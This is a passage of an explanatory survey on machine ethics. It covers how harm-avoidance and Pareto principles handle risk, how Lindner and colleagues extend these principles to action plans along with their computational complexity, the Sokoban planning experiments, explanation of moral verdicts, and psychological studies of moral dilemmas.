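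Their preferred way out is to devote one's life to improving the very long-term future, so that the expected long-run benefits are large enough to justify acting. This is extremely demanding, and it would not help a robot that follows do-no-harm, however large the benefits.

### Setting a probability threshold

The simplest repair is to forbid an action only if its chance of causing harm exceeds some limit. With a limit of one in 10,000, the robot could give a vaccine that kills one recipient in a million.

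This rule treats one death and a million deaths alike, and it lets small risks add up. A robot that takes an independent risk of one in 10,000 on 10,000 occasions never breaks the rule, but it has a 63% chance of harming someone. Raising the limit for actions with greater potential benefits would make the rule more flexible, but Kolker and colleagues warn that it could soon turn into an elaborate form of utilitarianism.

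### Limiting expected harm

Another fix accounts for the size of the harm. Richens and colleagues measure the harm in each possible outcome relative to a default action, then average the harm across outcomes.

They illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A riskier treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients recover. But half of the patients the riskier treatment kills would have recovered without it, so its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 deaths per patient. The first treatment has an expected harm of zero.

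Richens and colleagues then subtract the harm from the utility, multiplied by a number λ that they call *harm aversion*:

V = U − λh.

With λ = 1 and a utility of 1 for recovery, the milder treatment scores 0.8 and the riskier one 0.7. But λ only weights harm and doesn't limit it. If the riskier treatment improved until it cured 90% of patients and killed 10%, its expected harm would be 0.05 and its score 0.85, higher than the milder treatment's. A designer who wants to stay closer to do-no-harm could instead cap expected harm at, say, 0.01 deaths per patient. That cap would rule out both versions of the riskier treatment, however many patients they cured.

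The two treatments look identical in a record of who recovered, so under either approach the robot also needs a causal model of which patients would have recovered untreated.

The paralysis argument applies to both approaches if the model includes unforeseeable effects. If an errand will indirectly save 1,000 people and kill 1,000 others, a utilitarian can cancel the two effects, but a harm-averse robot with λ = 0.1 counts them as a net loss of 100 lives. A cap on expected harm would forbid the errand.

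### Whether the choice could be defended afterwards

In Hansson's procedure of *hypothetical retrospection*, an agent considers whether it could defend its choice after each way things might turn out. In one of his examples, someone can have an apple or toss a coin for a free holiday in Hawaii. Someone who tosses the coin and loses can still defend the choice, because the chance was good and the holiday is worth far more than an apple. Someone who takes the apple has no such defence for missing that chance.

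Kolker, Dennis and colleagues turn this into a program. For do-no-harm, an outcome of one action counts against an outcome of another if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

- Did the other action's outcome involve causing harm when this one did not?
- Did the other action have a higher probability of causing harm?

The program chooses an action whose outcomes all survive such objections. If no such action exists, it chooses the one whose surviving outcomes have the highest total probability.

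If do-no-harm is the only principle, this brings back the strict rule. Refraining has no chance of causing harm, so there is no objection to it, whereas any risky action could cause harm that the robot would have avoided by refraining.

The procedure becomes more permissive when it also considers utility. Suppose that only deaths count, that one vaccination in a million is fatal, and that one unvaccinated patient in 100 dies of the infection, which the vaccine always prevents. The robot would be unable to defend its choice in one case in a million if it vaccinated and in one case in 100 if it did not, so it vaccinates.

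The researchers tested the program on a library system that can recommend a useful book to a student the night before an exam. The recommendation raises the student's chance of passing from 30% to 54%, but relies on other students' borrowing records. If only passing matters, the program recommends the book. If the program also includes a rule against misusing data, recommending is open to objection whatever the outcome, while not recommending is open to objection only if the student fails, which has a 70% chance. The program therefore does not recommend the book.

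Their 2025 paper extends the method to sequences of actions. The planner first discards every plan that another plan dominates on expected results, then compares the rest by retrospection. In the test case, Hal will probably die without insulin and can steal some from Carla, who might die without it. If their lives have equal priority, Hal steals the insulin. Adding a rule against theft does not change his decision, although it makes the choice harder to defend. But if Carla's life takes priority, Hal must stay at home, because no risk to her is acceptable. Ranking do-no-harm above utility would likewise stop the vaccinating robot from vaccinating.

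Retrospection also handles the size of a harm poorly. Suppose a robot must choose between a 0.2% risk of killing one person and a 0.1% risk of killing a million. Do-no-harm favors the second option because it is less likely to cause harm, while utility favors the first because the possible disaster is much smaller. Under the 2023 procedure, the robot would risk killing a million people, because it would be unable to defend that choice in only 0.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for the other. A limit on expected harm handles this case better.

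### Pareto before and after the event

For the Pareto principle, uncertainty raises a different problem. The robot can compare people's *prospects* before the event or their *results* after it, which economists call *ex ante* and *ex post* comparisons. Suppose that a care robot can give Ann and Ben a weak painkiller each, or toss a fair coin and give the winner a strong one. Their pain-free hours are:

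| Option | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weak painkiller each | Ann 4, Ben 4 | Ann 4, Ben 4 | Ann 4, Ben 4 |
| Toss for the strong one | Ann 10, Ben 0 | Ann 0, Ben 10 | Ann 5, Ben 5 |

Ann and Ben can each expect five hours of pain relief if the robot tosses the coin, but only four if it gives them the weak painkillers. Tossing dominates when the robot compares expected relief, so it must toss. But however the coin lands, one of them will get less than four hours. Neither option therefore dominates when the robot compares actual results, and it may choose either.

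Comparing people's prospects rules out every option that comparing results rules out, and sometimes others too. If one option is at least as good as another for everyone however chance turns out, and better for someone in some outcomes, it also gives everyone prospects at least as good and gives someone better prospects.

The riskier treatment creates the same split for a single patient. It improves the patient's prospects by raising the chance of survival from 50% to 80%. But it also kills some patients who would have lived without it, so Richens and colleagues, who compare results before averaging them, find an expected harm of 0.1.

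Some critics of the paralysis argument reply that a drive to the supermarket makes no particular person's prospects worse, since nobody can say whom it will eventually kill or save, and that it improves the driver's. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with an example adapted from Frances Kamm. A town considers buying an ambulance whose software will prevent it from braking for a pedestrian whenever stopping would cause more deaths among the patients aboard. The ambulance improves everyone's prospects if all the residents are equally likely to be pedestrians or patients, but MacAskill and Mogensen still think it would be wrong for the town to use it.

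Many people would agree, but this does not show that prospects never justify a risk. Vaccination programmes also kill a few people who would otherwise have lived, and improved prospects are a large part of their defence. One difference is that the ambulance drives on after it has detected the person it will kill. By then the pedestrian's prospects are terrible, and a robot that compared prospects again would find that neither braking nor driving on dominates. The same principle can therefore give different verdicts on the town's decision and the ambulance's.

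### One choice or many

Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, argues that a designer's standpoint should depend on whom the machine acts for. If it acts for its individual user, the designer should consider one decision at a time, as a human in that position would. If it acts for the manufacturer or the regulator, the designer should consider all the decisions that such machines will make.

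In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. The gamble saves 1.5 people on average, but many people would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. If the centre has to decide 100 independent cases like this at once, always choosing the certain rescue seems unreasonable, because it saves 100 people, while always gambling saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100.

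In her other example, a self-driving car has a 0.3% chance of killing a pedestrian stumbling at the roadside if it stays in its lane. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Over 100,000 such cases, staying in lane kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200.

A probability threshold can give different results for a single decision and for a whole fleet. With a limit of 0.2% for each decision, the car must change lanes. But over 100,000 cases either policy is virtually certain to kill someone, so the same limit applied to the whole fleet would forbid both. Expected harm gives the same ranking at both scales because it adds up across cases. If the designer counts deaths from staying in lane as harm done by the car, changing lanes causes two thirds as much expected harm as staying, whether in one case or in 100,000.

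The Pareto principle can also give different results for a single case and for a policy. In a single case, staying in lane is safer for the people in the other car and changing lanes is safer for the pedestrian, so neither option dominates. If everyone is equally likely to be in any of the three positions, a policy of changing lanes lowers everyone's risk, so the principle requires that policy when the designer compares prospects. But someone who travels by car and never walks beside a busy road would be safer if the cars stayed in lane. If there is even one such person, the policy of changing lanes no longer dominates, and the principle permits the manufacturer to choose either policy.

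## Checking whole plans and explaining verdicts

A robot carrying out a task makes a series of choices, and each affects what the next can achieve. Judging these choices one by one can make do-no-harm too strict or too lenient. Suppose a surgical robot cuts a patient open, removes a tumour and closes the wound. Judged on its own, the cut is forbidden because it causes an open wound, even though the operation as a whole leaves none. Now suppose a cleaning robot turns on two taps and leaves, and either tap is enough to flood the bathroom. Neither tap is a but-for cause of the flood, because the other would cause it anyway, so the principle permits both actions.

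The utilitarian principle has a similar problem. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent judging each action in isolation could never accept a temporary loss for a larger gain later. They therefore apply HERA's principles to whole plans in a 2018 workshop paper, a 2019 conference paper and a 2020 journal article, *Evaluation of the moral permissibility of action plans*.

### From single actions to plans

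A planning model describes a situation by variables whose values change over time, such as the position of a lever. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and effects, which may depend on the circumstances. Some events happen by themselves at fixed times. In the trolley case, the only action is to pull the lever. At time 1 the trolley moves onto the track the lever is set to, and at time 2 it kills whoever is there. Facts and actions have utilities, as in a causal agency model, but only facts that hold in the final state count as consequences.

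Lindner and colleagues define do-no-harm for plans so that a plan π is permissible if and only if every bad fact in its final state also holds in the final state of every plan π′ made by replacing some of the actions in π with doing nothing. Doing nothing takes up a time step, so later actions keep their places. If skipping one action makes a later one impossible, the agent skips that one too.

For a plan with a single action, this is the but-for test. An empty plan is always permissible because it contains nothing to skip.

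### Why every subset matters

Suppose a patient's room is cold, which is bad. A robot turns on the heating and then opens a window, so the room ends up cold again. This outcome is no worse than the starting state or what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, so neither comparison shows any harm. Lindner and colleagues still forbid the plan, because the room would have been warm if the robot had skipped only the window. In their view, a robot may not bring back a harm it has removed.

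Now suppose the robot turns on the heating and opens two windows, either of which is enough to cool the room. There are eight ways to choose which of the three actions to skip, including skipping none. The room ends up warm in only one of them, where the robot turns on the heating and leaves both windows closed. A program that tried skipping each action on its own, and then all three together, would miss this case.

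A plan with n actions has 2<sup>n</sup> subsets to skip. For 20 actions that is 1,048,576, and each further action doubles the number.

The test does not count harm that the plan itself repairs, so it permits the tumour operation if the only bad facts are the tumour and an open wound. Weld and Etzioni's *dont-disturb* rule would forbid even a temporary wound. Lindner and colleagues can reproduce that stricter behaviour by adding a fact that becomes true when the harm occurs and stays true. With such a fact for the incision, do-no-harm again forbids the operation.

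### When no plan satisfies both principles

The 2019 paper gives no Pareto test for plans. A natural test forbids a plan if some other sequence of actions leads to a final state that dominates the plan's final state. When the choice is between single actions and refraining has no effects, some option always satisfies both do-no-harm and the Pareto principle, but this guarantee fails for plans.

Suppose a patient is lying in bed in pain. A robot can move him to a wheelchair, which stops the pain but makes him dizzy. From the wheelchair, it can move him to a window seat, where the dizziness ends and the pain returns, but he can enjoy the view. The robot can do nothing else.

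| Plan | Good consequences | Bad consequences | Do-no-harm | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave him in bed | None | *pain* | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Wheelchair | None | *dizziness* | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Wheelchair, then window seat | *view* | *pain* | Forbidden | Permitted |

The window seat dominates the bed. Yet do-no-harm forbids moving him there, because he would have been free of pain if the robot had stopped at the wheelchair. The proof for single actions assumed that anything that dominates a harmless option is also harmless. This no longer holds when the robot must also compare a plan with its parts.

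A designer could restore the guarantee by comparing each plan only with doing nothing. Moving the patient to the window seat would then be permissible, because every bad fact there already holds when the patient stays in bed. But this test would also permit the robot to heat a cold room and then open the window, making the room cold again. The weaker test seems better in the patient's case, because the patient can't have the view without the pain returning, whereas opening the window in the heated room achieves nothing.

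### The Asimovian principle and harm as a means

The Asimovian principle permits a plan if and only if no other sequence of actions avoids any of the bad facts in the plan's final state. Lindner and colleagues prove that do-no-harm also permits every such plan. Suppose the Asimovian principle permits a plan π, and let f be any bad fact in π's final state. No sequence of actions avoids f. Skipping parts of π only produces another sequence of actions, which doesn't avoid f either, so do-no-harm permits π.

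The proof requires the alternatives to include sequences that don't achieve the agent's goal, because a shortened plan may not achieve it. Lindner and colleagues evidently intend this, since they count doing nothing as an alternative to pulling the lever, although it does not save the five people.

Under the do-no-instrumental-harm principle, a plan is permissible if no bad fact in its final state is a means to any of its goals. A fact m is a *means* to a goal fact e if the plan achieves e, but would fail to do so if the effect m were deleted from some of the actions or events that produce m.

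This definition replaces an earlier proposal by Govindarajulu and Bringsjord. Roughly, their proposal says that if an action requires an effect, that effect is a means to whatever later actions achieve. Lindner and colleagues give the counterexample of a robot that announces tea, which makes Bob and Alice want some, and then serves Bob first and Alice second. Under the earlier proposal, Bob's wish for tea would count as a means to Alice getting hers. Under the new definition it does not, because Alice would still get her tea if Bob did not want any.

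Here too, one has to consider deleting different subsets of occurrences. If a robot lights a room with both a lamp and a candle, the light is a means to seeing an object, but one has to delete both sources of light to show this. Deleting every occurrence does not always work. If a robot presses a toggle switch twice, deleting both presses does not change the lamp's final state, but deleting one does.

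The earlier claim that do-no-instrumental-harm forbids some plans that do-no-harm permits is based on a small example by Lindner and colleagues. An action makes a neutral fact p and a bad fact h true. An event then achieves the goal if p and h are both true or both false, and makes h true either way.

| | p before the event | h before the event | Goal achieved | h at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
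| The plan as it stands | True | True | Yes | True |
| The plan without its effect h | True | False | No | True |
| The plan with the action skipped | False | False | Yes | True |

Do-no-harm permits the plan because h holds at the end even if the agent skips the action. Do-no-instrumental-harm forbids it because deleting the effect h makes the plan miss its goal. Oddly, the agent in this example could have reached the goal by doing nothing, but the verdicts stay the same if the event achieves the goal only when p and h are both true. One such case is a surgeon who kills a fatally poisoned patient for the organs, provided that the model makes the transplants depend on the death.

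Double effect for plans includes the do-no-instrumental-harm test. Its last condition requires the utilities of everything in the final state to add up to more than zero, whereas the version for single actions counts only what the action *causes*. A robot's plan could therefore fail double effect because of a disaster elsewhere in the model that the robot had no part in.

### The cost of checking a plan

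The deontological principle is easier to check than the others, because the program only has to look up whether each action in the plan is bad in itself. This takes *linear time*, meaning that a plan twice as long takes about twice as long to check.

| Principle | What the program must rule out | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | A bad action in the plan | Linear time |
| Do-no-harm | A subset of actions whose omission avoids a harm | co-NP-complete |
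| Do-no-instrumental-harm | A subset of harmful effects that the goal depends on | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | The same, plus four quick checks | co-NP-complete |
| Asimovian | Any course of action that avoids a harm | PSPACE-complete |
| Utilitarian | Any course of action with a higher total | PSPACE-complete |
| Pareto | Any course of action that dominates | PSPACE-complete |

The results are those of Lindner and colleagues, except for the Pareto row, which follows from their argument about utilitarianism.

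A problem is in *co-NP* if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. A proof that a plan violates do-no-harm can consist of a bad fact and a list of actions to skip. A program can check this by running the plan without those actions and confirming that the fact is no longer true. Finding the right list is the difficult part. A *complete* problem is among the hardest in its class, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

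*PSPACE* is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, however long the computation takes. It includes all of co-NP and probably much more. Deciding whether a planning task has any solution is PSPACE-complete. Even the shortest solution can be extremely long, so there may be no short proof that one exists.

### Why do-no-harm is hard to check

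The proof for do-no-harm starts from *3SAT*, a standard hard problem. Its input is a set of clauses, such as "v1 or v2 or not v3", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Lindner and colleagues translate any such puzzle into a plan. All variables start as false, and the only bad fact is that b is false. The plan has four stages:

1. For each variable, one action sets it to true.
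2. For each clause, one action marks it as satisfied if it is true at that point.
3. An action G achieves the goal, and also sets b to true if every clause is marked.
4. An action B sets b to false.

The plan ends with the harm because B comes last. To avoid the harm, the agent must skip B, and G must have set b to true. G does this only if every clause is true. The agent can choose the assignment by skipping actions in stage 1, which leaves their variables false. The harm is therefore avoidable if and only if the puzzle has a solution.

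With the clauses "v1 or v2" and "not v1 or not v2", for example, the full plan makes both variables true, and the second clause fails. Skipping only B does not help. Skipping B and the action for v1 leaves v1 false and v2 true, which satisfies both clauses, so the plan violates do-no-harm. (Clauses in 3SAT have three parts, but the method is the same.)

Both the 2018 workshop paper and the 2019 conference paper misprint stage 3 and have G set b to *false*. Nothing could then make b true, so the harm would be unavoidable and every such plan permissible. Both papers also call *impermissibility* co-NP-hard, but the argument shows that it is NP-hard and that permissibility is therefore co-NP-hard. With these corrections the proof works. It relies on the same pattern as the heated room, since G removes a harm that existed at the start and B brings it back.

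### Extending the result to the Pareto principle

For utilitarianism, Lindner and colleagues take an arbitrary planning task and add two facts, g1 and g2, each with a utility of +1, while everything else has a utility of zero. One new action makes g1 true at any time, and another makes g2 true, but only once the agent has reached the original goal. The new goal is g1, and the plan to check is the single action that makes g1 true.

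This plan ends with a total of 1. The agent can also obtain g2, for a total of 2, if and only if the original task has a solution. Checking whether the plan is permissible is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether a planning task can be solved.

The same construction works for the Pareto principle. There are no bad facts, and the plan's only good fact is g1. A final state dominates the plan's final state if and only if it contains both g1 and g2, and reaching such a state again requires solving the original task. The Pareto test is therefore at least as hard as planning. It is also no harder, because a program can guess a dominating state, check it, and then search for a way to reach it one step at a time, storing only the current state. Problems solvable by guessing in this way are still in PSPACE. The result is the same whether the test considers all final states or only those that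 reach the agent's goal, because any dominating state contains the new goal g1.

Checking whether a plan satisfies both principles is also PSPACE-complete. Nothing in this construction is bad, so do-no-harm permits every plan, and the combined test gives the same answer as the Pareto test.

These complexity results are for the worst case. Do-no-harm is easy to check if the final state contains no bad facts, because there is nothing to avoid. For the Asimovian principle, a program can run an ordinary planner once for each bad fact in the final state to search for a way to avoid that fact.

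### Finding harmless plans

A robot needs to find a permissible plan as well as check one. In *Moral Planning*, a master's project at the University of Freiburg, Benninger (2018) tested several methods on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes crates onto marked squares. In the version tested, the player kills a cat by walking or pushing a crate onto its square, and a train crashes if a crate is on the tracks when it passes.

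The program searches for plans with A*, which repeatedly extends the partial plan with the lowest estimated total cost, meaning the cost so far plus an estimate of the remaining cost. A later action may repair harm done by an earlier one, so the program cannot discard a partial plan just because it is harmful. One approach runs this search normally and applies the do-no-harm test only to finished plans. Others add a penalty for harm during the search, counting either every bad fact or only those that the agent could have avoided by skipping actions.

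The table gives the results for searches without an estimate of the remaining cost. A dash means the program found no plan within an hour.

| Puzzle | Steps if harm is ignored | Steps in the harmless plan | Seconds, testing finished plans only | Seconds, penalty for all bad facts | Seconds, penalty for avoidable bad facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: avoidable crash | 8 | 10 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
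| 2: cat, unavoidable crash | 7 | 9 | 0.035 | 0.037 | 3.523 |
| 3: cat, long detour | 5 | 22 | 0.216 | 0.168 | 0.321 |
| 4: puzzle 3 with an unavoidable crash | 5 | 22 | 851 | 744 | – |

Ordinary A*, which ignores harm, took at most 0.006 seconds on each puzzle. Its plans crash the train in puzzle 1 and kill the cat in the others.

Puzzles 3 and 4 differ only in a train crash that nobody can prevent. Puzzle 3 ends without any bad facts, so the program accepts the 22-step plan at once. In puzzle 4 it must confirm that the crash would happen whichever actions the player skipped, which means trying 4,194,304 subsets of the actions. Harmful plans are much quicker to reject. The program considered 4,674 finished plans in puzzle 4, and for nearly all of them, a comparison with doing nothing was enough to show that the player was at fault. The penalty for avoidable bad facts was slowest because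 it requires the same exhaustive check for every harmless partial plan.

A standard estimate of the remaining cost helped little and sometimes slowed the search. The estimate leaves out harm, so it keeps leading the search back to the short route over the cat.

### How the description of an action changes the verdict

Benninger also found that the verdict depends on how the modeller describes the actions. In one puzzle, a crate stands on the tracks and a train is due. In the plan, the player walks two squares to the right and pushes a different crate up onto the goal. If the player waited instead of taking the first step and then followed the rest of the plan, the push would move the crate on the tracks out of the way and prevent the crash, so do-no-harm forbids the plan.

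But the planner describes each step by its exact squares, such as "move from square 2 to square 3". After a skipped step the player is in the wrong place, so the later moves become impossible and the program skips them too. The crash then looks unavoidable, so the program permits the plan. Benninger considers this an error and fixed it by describing moves only by their direction. This increased the time the planner took to translate the puzzle from 0.07 to 32.9 seconds, so the experiments above use the original description.

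The corrected verdict is probably no better. The player did not put the crate on the tracks, and the train would have crashed if the player had done nothing. The plan is forbidden only because a clumsier version of it would have prevented the crash by accident. In such cases the subset test counts a failure to help as a harm, although do-no-harm is meant to distinguish the two.

### A cheaper test

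*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) uses a much simpler test. A plan causes a bad fact if the fact holds at the end and some action in the plan had it as an effect, so the program no longer needs to try any subsets.

The program can also build the test into the planning task. For each bad fact p, it adds a marker, *produced p*, which starts as false. Every action that makes p true also switches the marker on, and every action that makes p false switches it off. The modified goal also requires that, for each bad fact, either the fact or its marker be false. An ordinary planner that solves the modified task can produce only harmless plans, so it needs no separate check at the end. In Benninger's fourth puzzle, such a program would not have to search for ways the player might have prevented the crash.

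The tests disagree in some cases. On the overloaded boat, if the modeller writes the biggest person's death as an effect of throwing that person overboard, the simpler test forbids the throw, although the person would have drowned anyway. Its verdict then matches that of the Halpern-Pearl definition and conflicts with the Pareto principle in the same way.

The simpler test also requires the modeller to work out delayed effects by hand. Krarup and colleagues' planning models have no events that happen by themselves, so their trolley model lists the one person's death as a direct effect of pulling the lever. In the earlier model, the program could derive the death from the lever, the track and the moving trolley.

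### Later work on ethical planning

Later planners cover more kinds of moral requirement. *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (Grandi, Lorini and Parker, 2023) expresses values in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing how things change over time. A value such as "the patient is never in pain" can therefore cover what happens during a plan as well as how it ends. The agents rank their values by priority and use the ranking to compare plans. When the result also depends on other agents' actions, an agent can judge its own plan optimistically, pessimistically or by the responsibility it expects to bear. The planner by Kolker and colleagues, described under risk, handles uncertain outcomes.

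Someone still has to write the model and the rules. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) presents a prototype that shares this work between a person and a large language model. The person supplies a description of the planning problem and general principles such as beneficence or privacy. The system proposes specific rules for that situation, which the person reviews and ranks by priority before passing them to a planner. This could save a great deal of labour, but the planner's guarantees then depend on the quality of the person's review, because a planner that follows a badly drafted rule perfectly will still produce a bad plan.

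### Turning a verdict into reasons

A robot that refuses a task should be able to explain why. HERA could print the formula it evaluated, but formulas grow with the model, and most of their parts may be irrelevant to the verdict. Lindner and Möllney extract the relevant parts, and illustrate this with a trolley case that has one person on each track. Person 1 dies if the bystander does nothing, and person 2 dies if the bystander pulls the lever.

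Do-no-harm permits refraining. When the bystander refrains, person 1's death (d1) and person 2's survival (¬d2) are the facts that hold. An action cannot cause something that does not happen, so only these two facts can matter, and the principle reduces to

(¬Bad(d1) ∨ ¬Causes(*refrain*, d1)) ∧ (¬Bad(¬d2) ∨ ¬Causes(*refrain*, ¬d2)).

In words, person 1's death must be either not bad or not caused by refraining, and the same goes for person 2's survival.

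A *sufficient reason* is a smallest set of conditions that together guarantee the verdict. Logicians call this a *prime implicant* of the formula. To find them, one picks a condition from each bracket, which gives four:

- Refraining causes neither person 1's death nor person 2's survival.
- Refraining does not cause person 1's death, and person 2's survival is not bad.
- Person 1's death is not bad, and refraining does not cause person 2's survival.
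- Neither person 1's death nor person 2's survival is bad.

The paper misprints the formulas for the last two, but the explanation does not use them, because person 1's death *is* bad. So the robot can give either of the other two as a reason. For example, it can answer that refraining is permissible because it does not cause person 1's death and person 2's survival is not bad.

A *necessary reason*, which logicians call a *prime implicate*, is a smallest condition without which the verdict would change. Here, each bracket of the formula is a prime implicate. Lindner and Möllney then drop the parts that are false in the situation. Since person 1's death is bad, the first bracket becomes "refraining does not cause person 1's death". The other bracket stays whole, because the verdict would change only if person 2's survival were both bad and caused by refraining.

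The best short answer is usually a necessary reason that is also part of a sufficient one. The idea comes from the philosopher J. L. Mackie's analysis of causes. In this case, the only such reason why refraining is permissible is that it does not cause person 1's death.

For a forbidden action, the program negates the formula and proceeds in the same way. The only sufficient reason that pulling the lever is forbidden is that person 2's death is bad and pulling causes it. Each part of this reason is also necessary, since pulling would be permissible if the death were not bad or if pulling did not cause it.

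### Where explanations become difficult

Short answers are not always available. Suppose that pulling the lever kills two people. Either death alone is sufficient to forbid pulling it, so neither is necessary, and no necessary reason is part of a sufficient one. If the robot mentions only one death, a listener might conclude that saving that person would make the action permissible. The necessary reasons are longer, but they avoid this mistake because they show that something has to change about both deaths.

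Krarup and colleagues extend the method to plans. If a plan contains two actions that are bad in themselves, the deontological principle forbids it, and the badness of either one is a sufficient reason. To find the necessary reasons, the program looks for a smallest set that contains at least one condition from every sufficient reason. Here that set contains the badness of both actions, so the user learns that both must be removed.

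Their system also answers questions of the form "why A rather than B?". If a user asks why the robot refrained rather than pulling the lever, the system looks for a permissible plan that includes pulling it. If there is none, the system drops the moral constraint, builds a plan that includes pulling the lever, and reports which harm that plan would cause. An earlier paper, *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020), covers the full set of principles that Lindner and colleagues define for plans. The next section describes how Krarup and colleagues tested their explanations on people.

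Explanation by contrast suits the Pareto principle particularly well, because explaining why an option is forbidden requires naming a better one. The crew may not leave everyone aboard, because throwing the biggest person overboard saves three people without causing an additional death. To justify a *permitted* option, the robot has to name, for each alternative, something it makes worse, unless the alternative has exactly the same good and bad consequences. This is easy with two options but impractical with the millions of outcomes a planner may be able to reach.

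Under do-no-harm, it can also be easier to explain why a plan is forbidden than why one is permitted. A forbidden plan always has a short explanation, such as "the room would be warm if you had left both windows closed". But when a permitted plan ends with a bad fact, there may be no proof that it is permitted much shorter than going through all the subsets.

Computing the reasons can also be slow. Lindner and Möllney report that their program explains the do-no-harm verdict on refraining very quickly, but takes several minutes on a desktop computer to explain the double-effect verdict on the same action. The program lists all the prime implicants, and their number can grow exponentially.

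A machine may reach a correct verdict quickly and still give the wrong kind of reason for it. Lindner and Möllney borrow an example from the philosopher Michael Stocker, in which someone visits a friend in hospital. The friend would hope that the visitor came out of care, so explaining that the visit was permissible because it caused no harm would miss the point.

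## Evidence from people, robots and language models

The HERA researchers wanted their software to draw on moral psychology as well as philosophy, so they also tested whether their models predict how people respond to dilemmas. The utilitarian and Pareto principles agree about the boat case but not about the trolley case. Kuhnert and colleagues predicted that people would find the trolley case harder, because anyone drawn to both principles would have to resolve a conflict between them.

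### Which dilemmas people find harder

Sixty people took part in the study through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. The study used the trolley case, the boat case and the pregnancy case, in which doctors can save either a woman or her triplets. Participants saw the dilemmas in pairs and chose the harder decision in each pair, given that they should aim to save lives. They then rated how much harder it was on a slider from 0 (hardly more difficult) to 100 (extremely more difficult).

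| Pair | Chose the first as harder | Chose the second as harder | Average slider rating, first | Average slider rating, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy and trolley | 30 | 30 | 72 | 60 |
| Pregnancy and boat | 38 | 22 | 58 | 51 |
| Trolley and boat | 44 | 16 | 50 | 44 |

The choices matched the theory's predictions. Chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 44 to 16 less than once in 1,000 experiments. The 38 to 22 split is weaker evidence. Kuhnert and colleagues report it as significant at the 0.05 level, but an exact two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.052. Whether the value is just above or just below 0.05 matters little, and they describe their results as preliminary.

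Half of the 60 participants seem to have found the pregnancy case much harder than the trolley case, and the other half the reverse. If they had found the two equally hard and picked one at random, their slider ratings should have been near zero, but this pair has the highest ratings in the table. The sample is also too small to show that people in general are evenly split, since a 30–30 result is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 37% to 63%. Within each pair, slider ratings did not differ significantly between those who chose one case and those who chose the other, so the minority who found the boat case harder seem to have felt about as strongly as the majority.

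The trolley case may be harder because acting means killing someone who would otherwise live, rather than because of the Pareto principle. The results fit this explanation too. On the railway, do-no-harm forbids the action that the utilitarian principle requires, whereas the Pareto principle only permits the alternative. On the boat, do-no-harm permits the crew to throw the biggest person overboard.

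A dilemma in which a lifeguard can save either one swimmer or five others could separate the two explanations. Do-no-harm and the Pareto principle permit either rescue, but the utilitarian principle requires the lifeguard to save the five. The utilitarian and Pareto principles therefore disagree exactly as they do in the trolley case. If people find the lifeguard's choice easy, this disagreement is not what makes the trolley case hard.

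Kuhnert and colleagues also tested only one dilemma of the boat type, so some other feature of that story could explain the result. They call for a replication with more participants and better-balanced stories, and for interviews about people's reasons.

A person can find a decision hard and still be sure which option is right. Other psychologists have asked people directly whether they would kill one person to save several, and found them somewhat more willing if the victim is going to die anyway. People's judgments shift by degrees, whereas under do-no-harm (with the but-for test) and the Pareto principle, whether the victim would die anyway determines whether the killing is allowed.

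### Vaccination and the preference for inaction

Do-no-harm forbids vaccines that sometimes kill, and some people judge the same way. Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, describe a 1990 experiment by Ritov and Baron in which many participants opposed vaccination even though the side effects would cause only half as many deaths as the disease.

Psychologists call this preference *omission bias*. The word "bias" suggests a mistake, and by utilitarian standards the preference is one, but a defender of do-no-harm would say that the participants were right. The experiment cannot settle this disagreement, because it shows only how people judge, not whether they judge correctly.

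Baron and Goodwin explicitly define deontology as anything that systematically opposes utilitarian choices, because they want to find out why things sometimes turn out worse than they could have. That is a sensible research aim, but under this definition do-no-harm can only appear as a cause of bad results.

The vaccination experiment also does not show that the participants reject the Pareto principle. The vaccine may kill people whom the disease would have spared, so neither option dominates, and the principle permits both refusing and accepting the vaccine. Only someone who thinks vaccination is *wrong* goes beyond what the principle allows.

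### Can an experiment separate rules from inaction?

In most dilemmas of this kind, a person who refuses to act may be following a rule against killing or may prefer to do nothing. Gawronski and colleagues tried to separate these motives in 2017 by writing four versions of each story. In the standard version, acting leads to the better outcome but a moral norm forbids it. In the reversed version, a norm requires acting but the outcome of acting is worse. In the third version, the norm and the outcome both favour acting, and in the fourth, both favour inaction. If people refuse to act in all four versions, neither norms nor outcomes explain their answers, so the researchers attribute them to a preference for inaction.

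One of their stories is a version of Transplant. In the standard version, the participant is the surgeon. In the reversed version, another surgeon is about to kill a patient for the organs, and the participant can intervene. Baron and Goodwin object that the norm against killing is much stronger than any norm that requires people to stop others from killing, so the two versions do not test the same norm.

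HERA's do-no-harm principle makes the problem worse because it forbids acting in both versions of the dilemma. It forbids the killing in the standard version. It also forbids stopping the other surgeon, because that would be a but-for cause of the deaths of the patients who need the organs. They would have lived if the participant had done nothing. Under Gawronski and colleagues' method, someone who applies the principle consistently would therefore be scored as preferring inaction. Baron and Goodwin argue more generally that following "first, do no harm" in a series of dilemmas where both options lead to harm looks exactly like a bias against acting.

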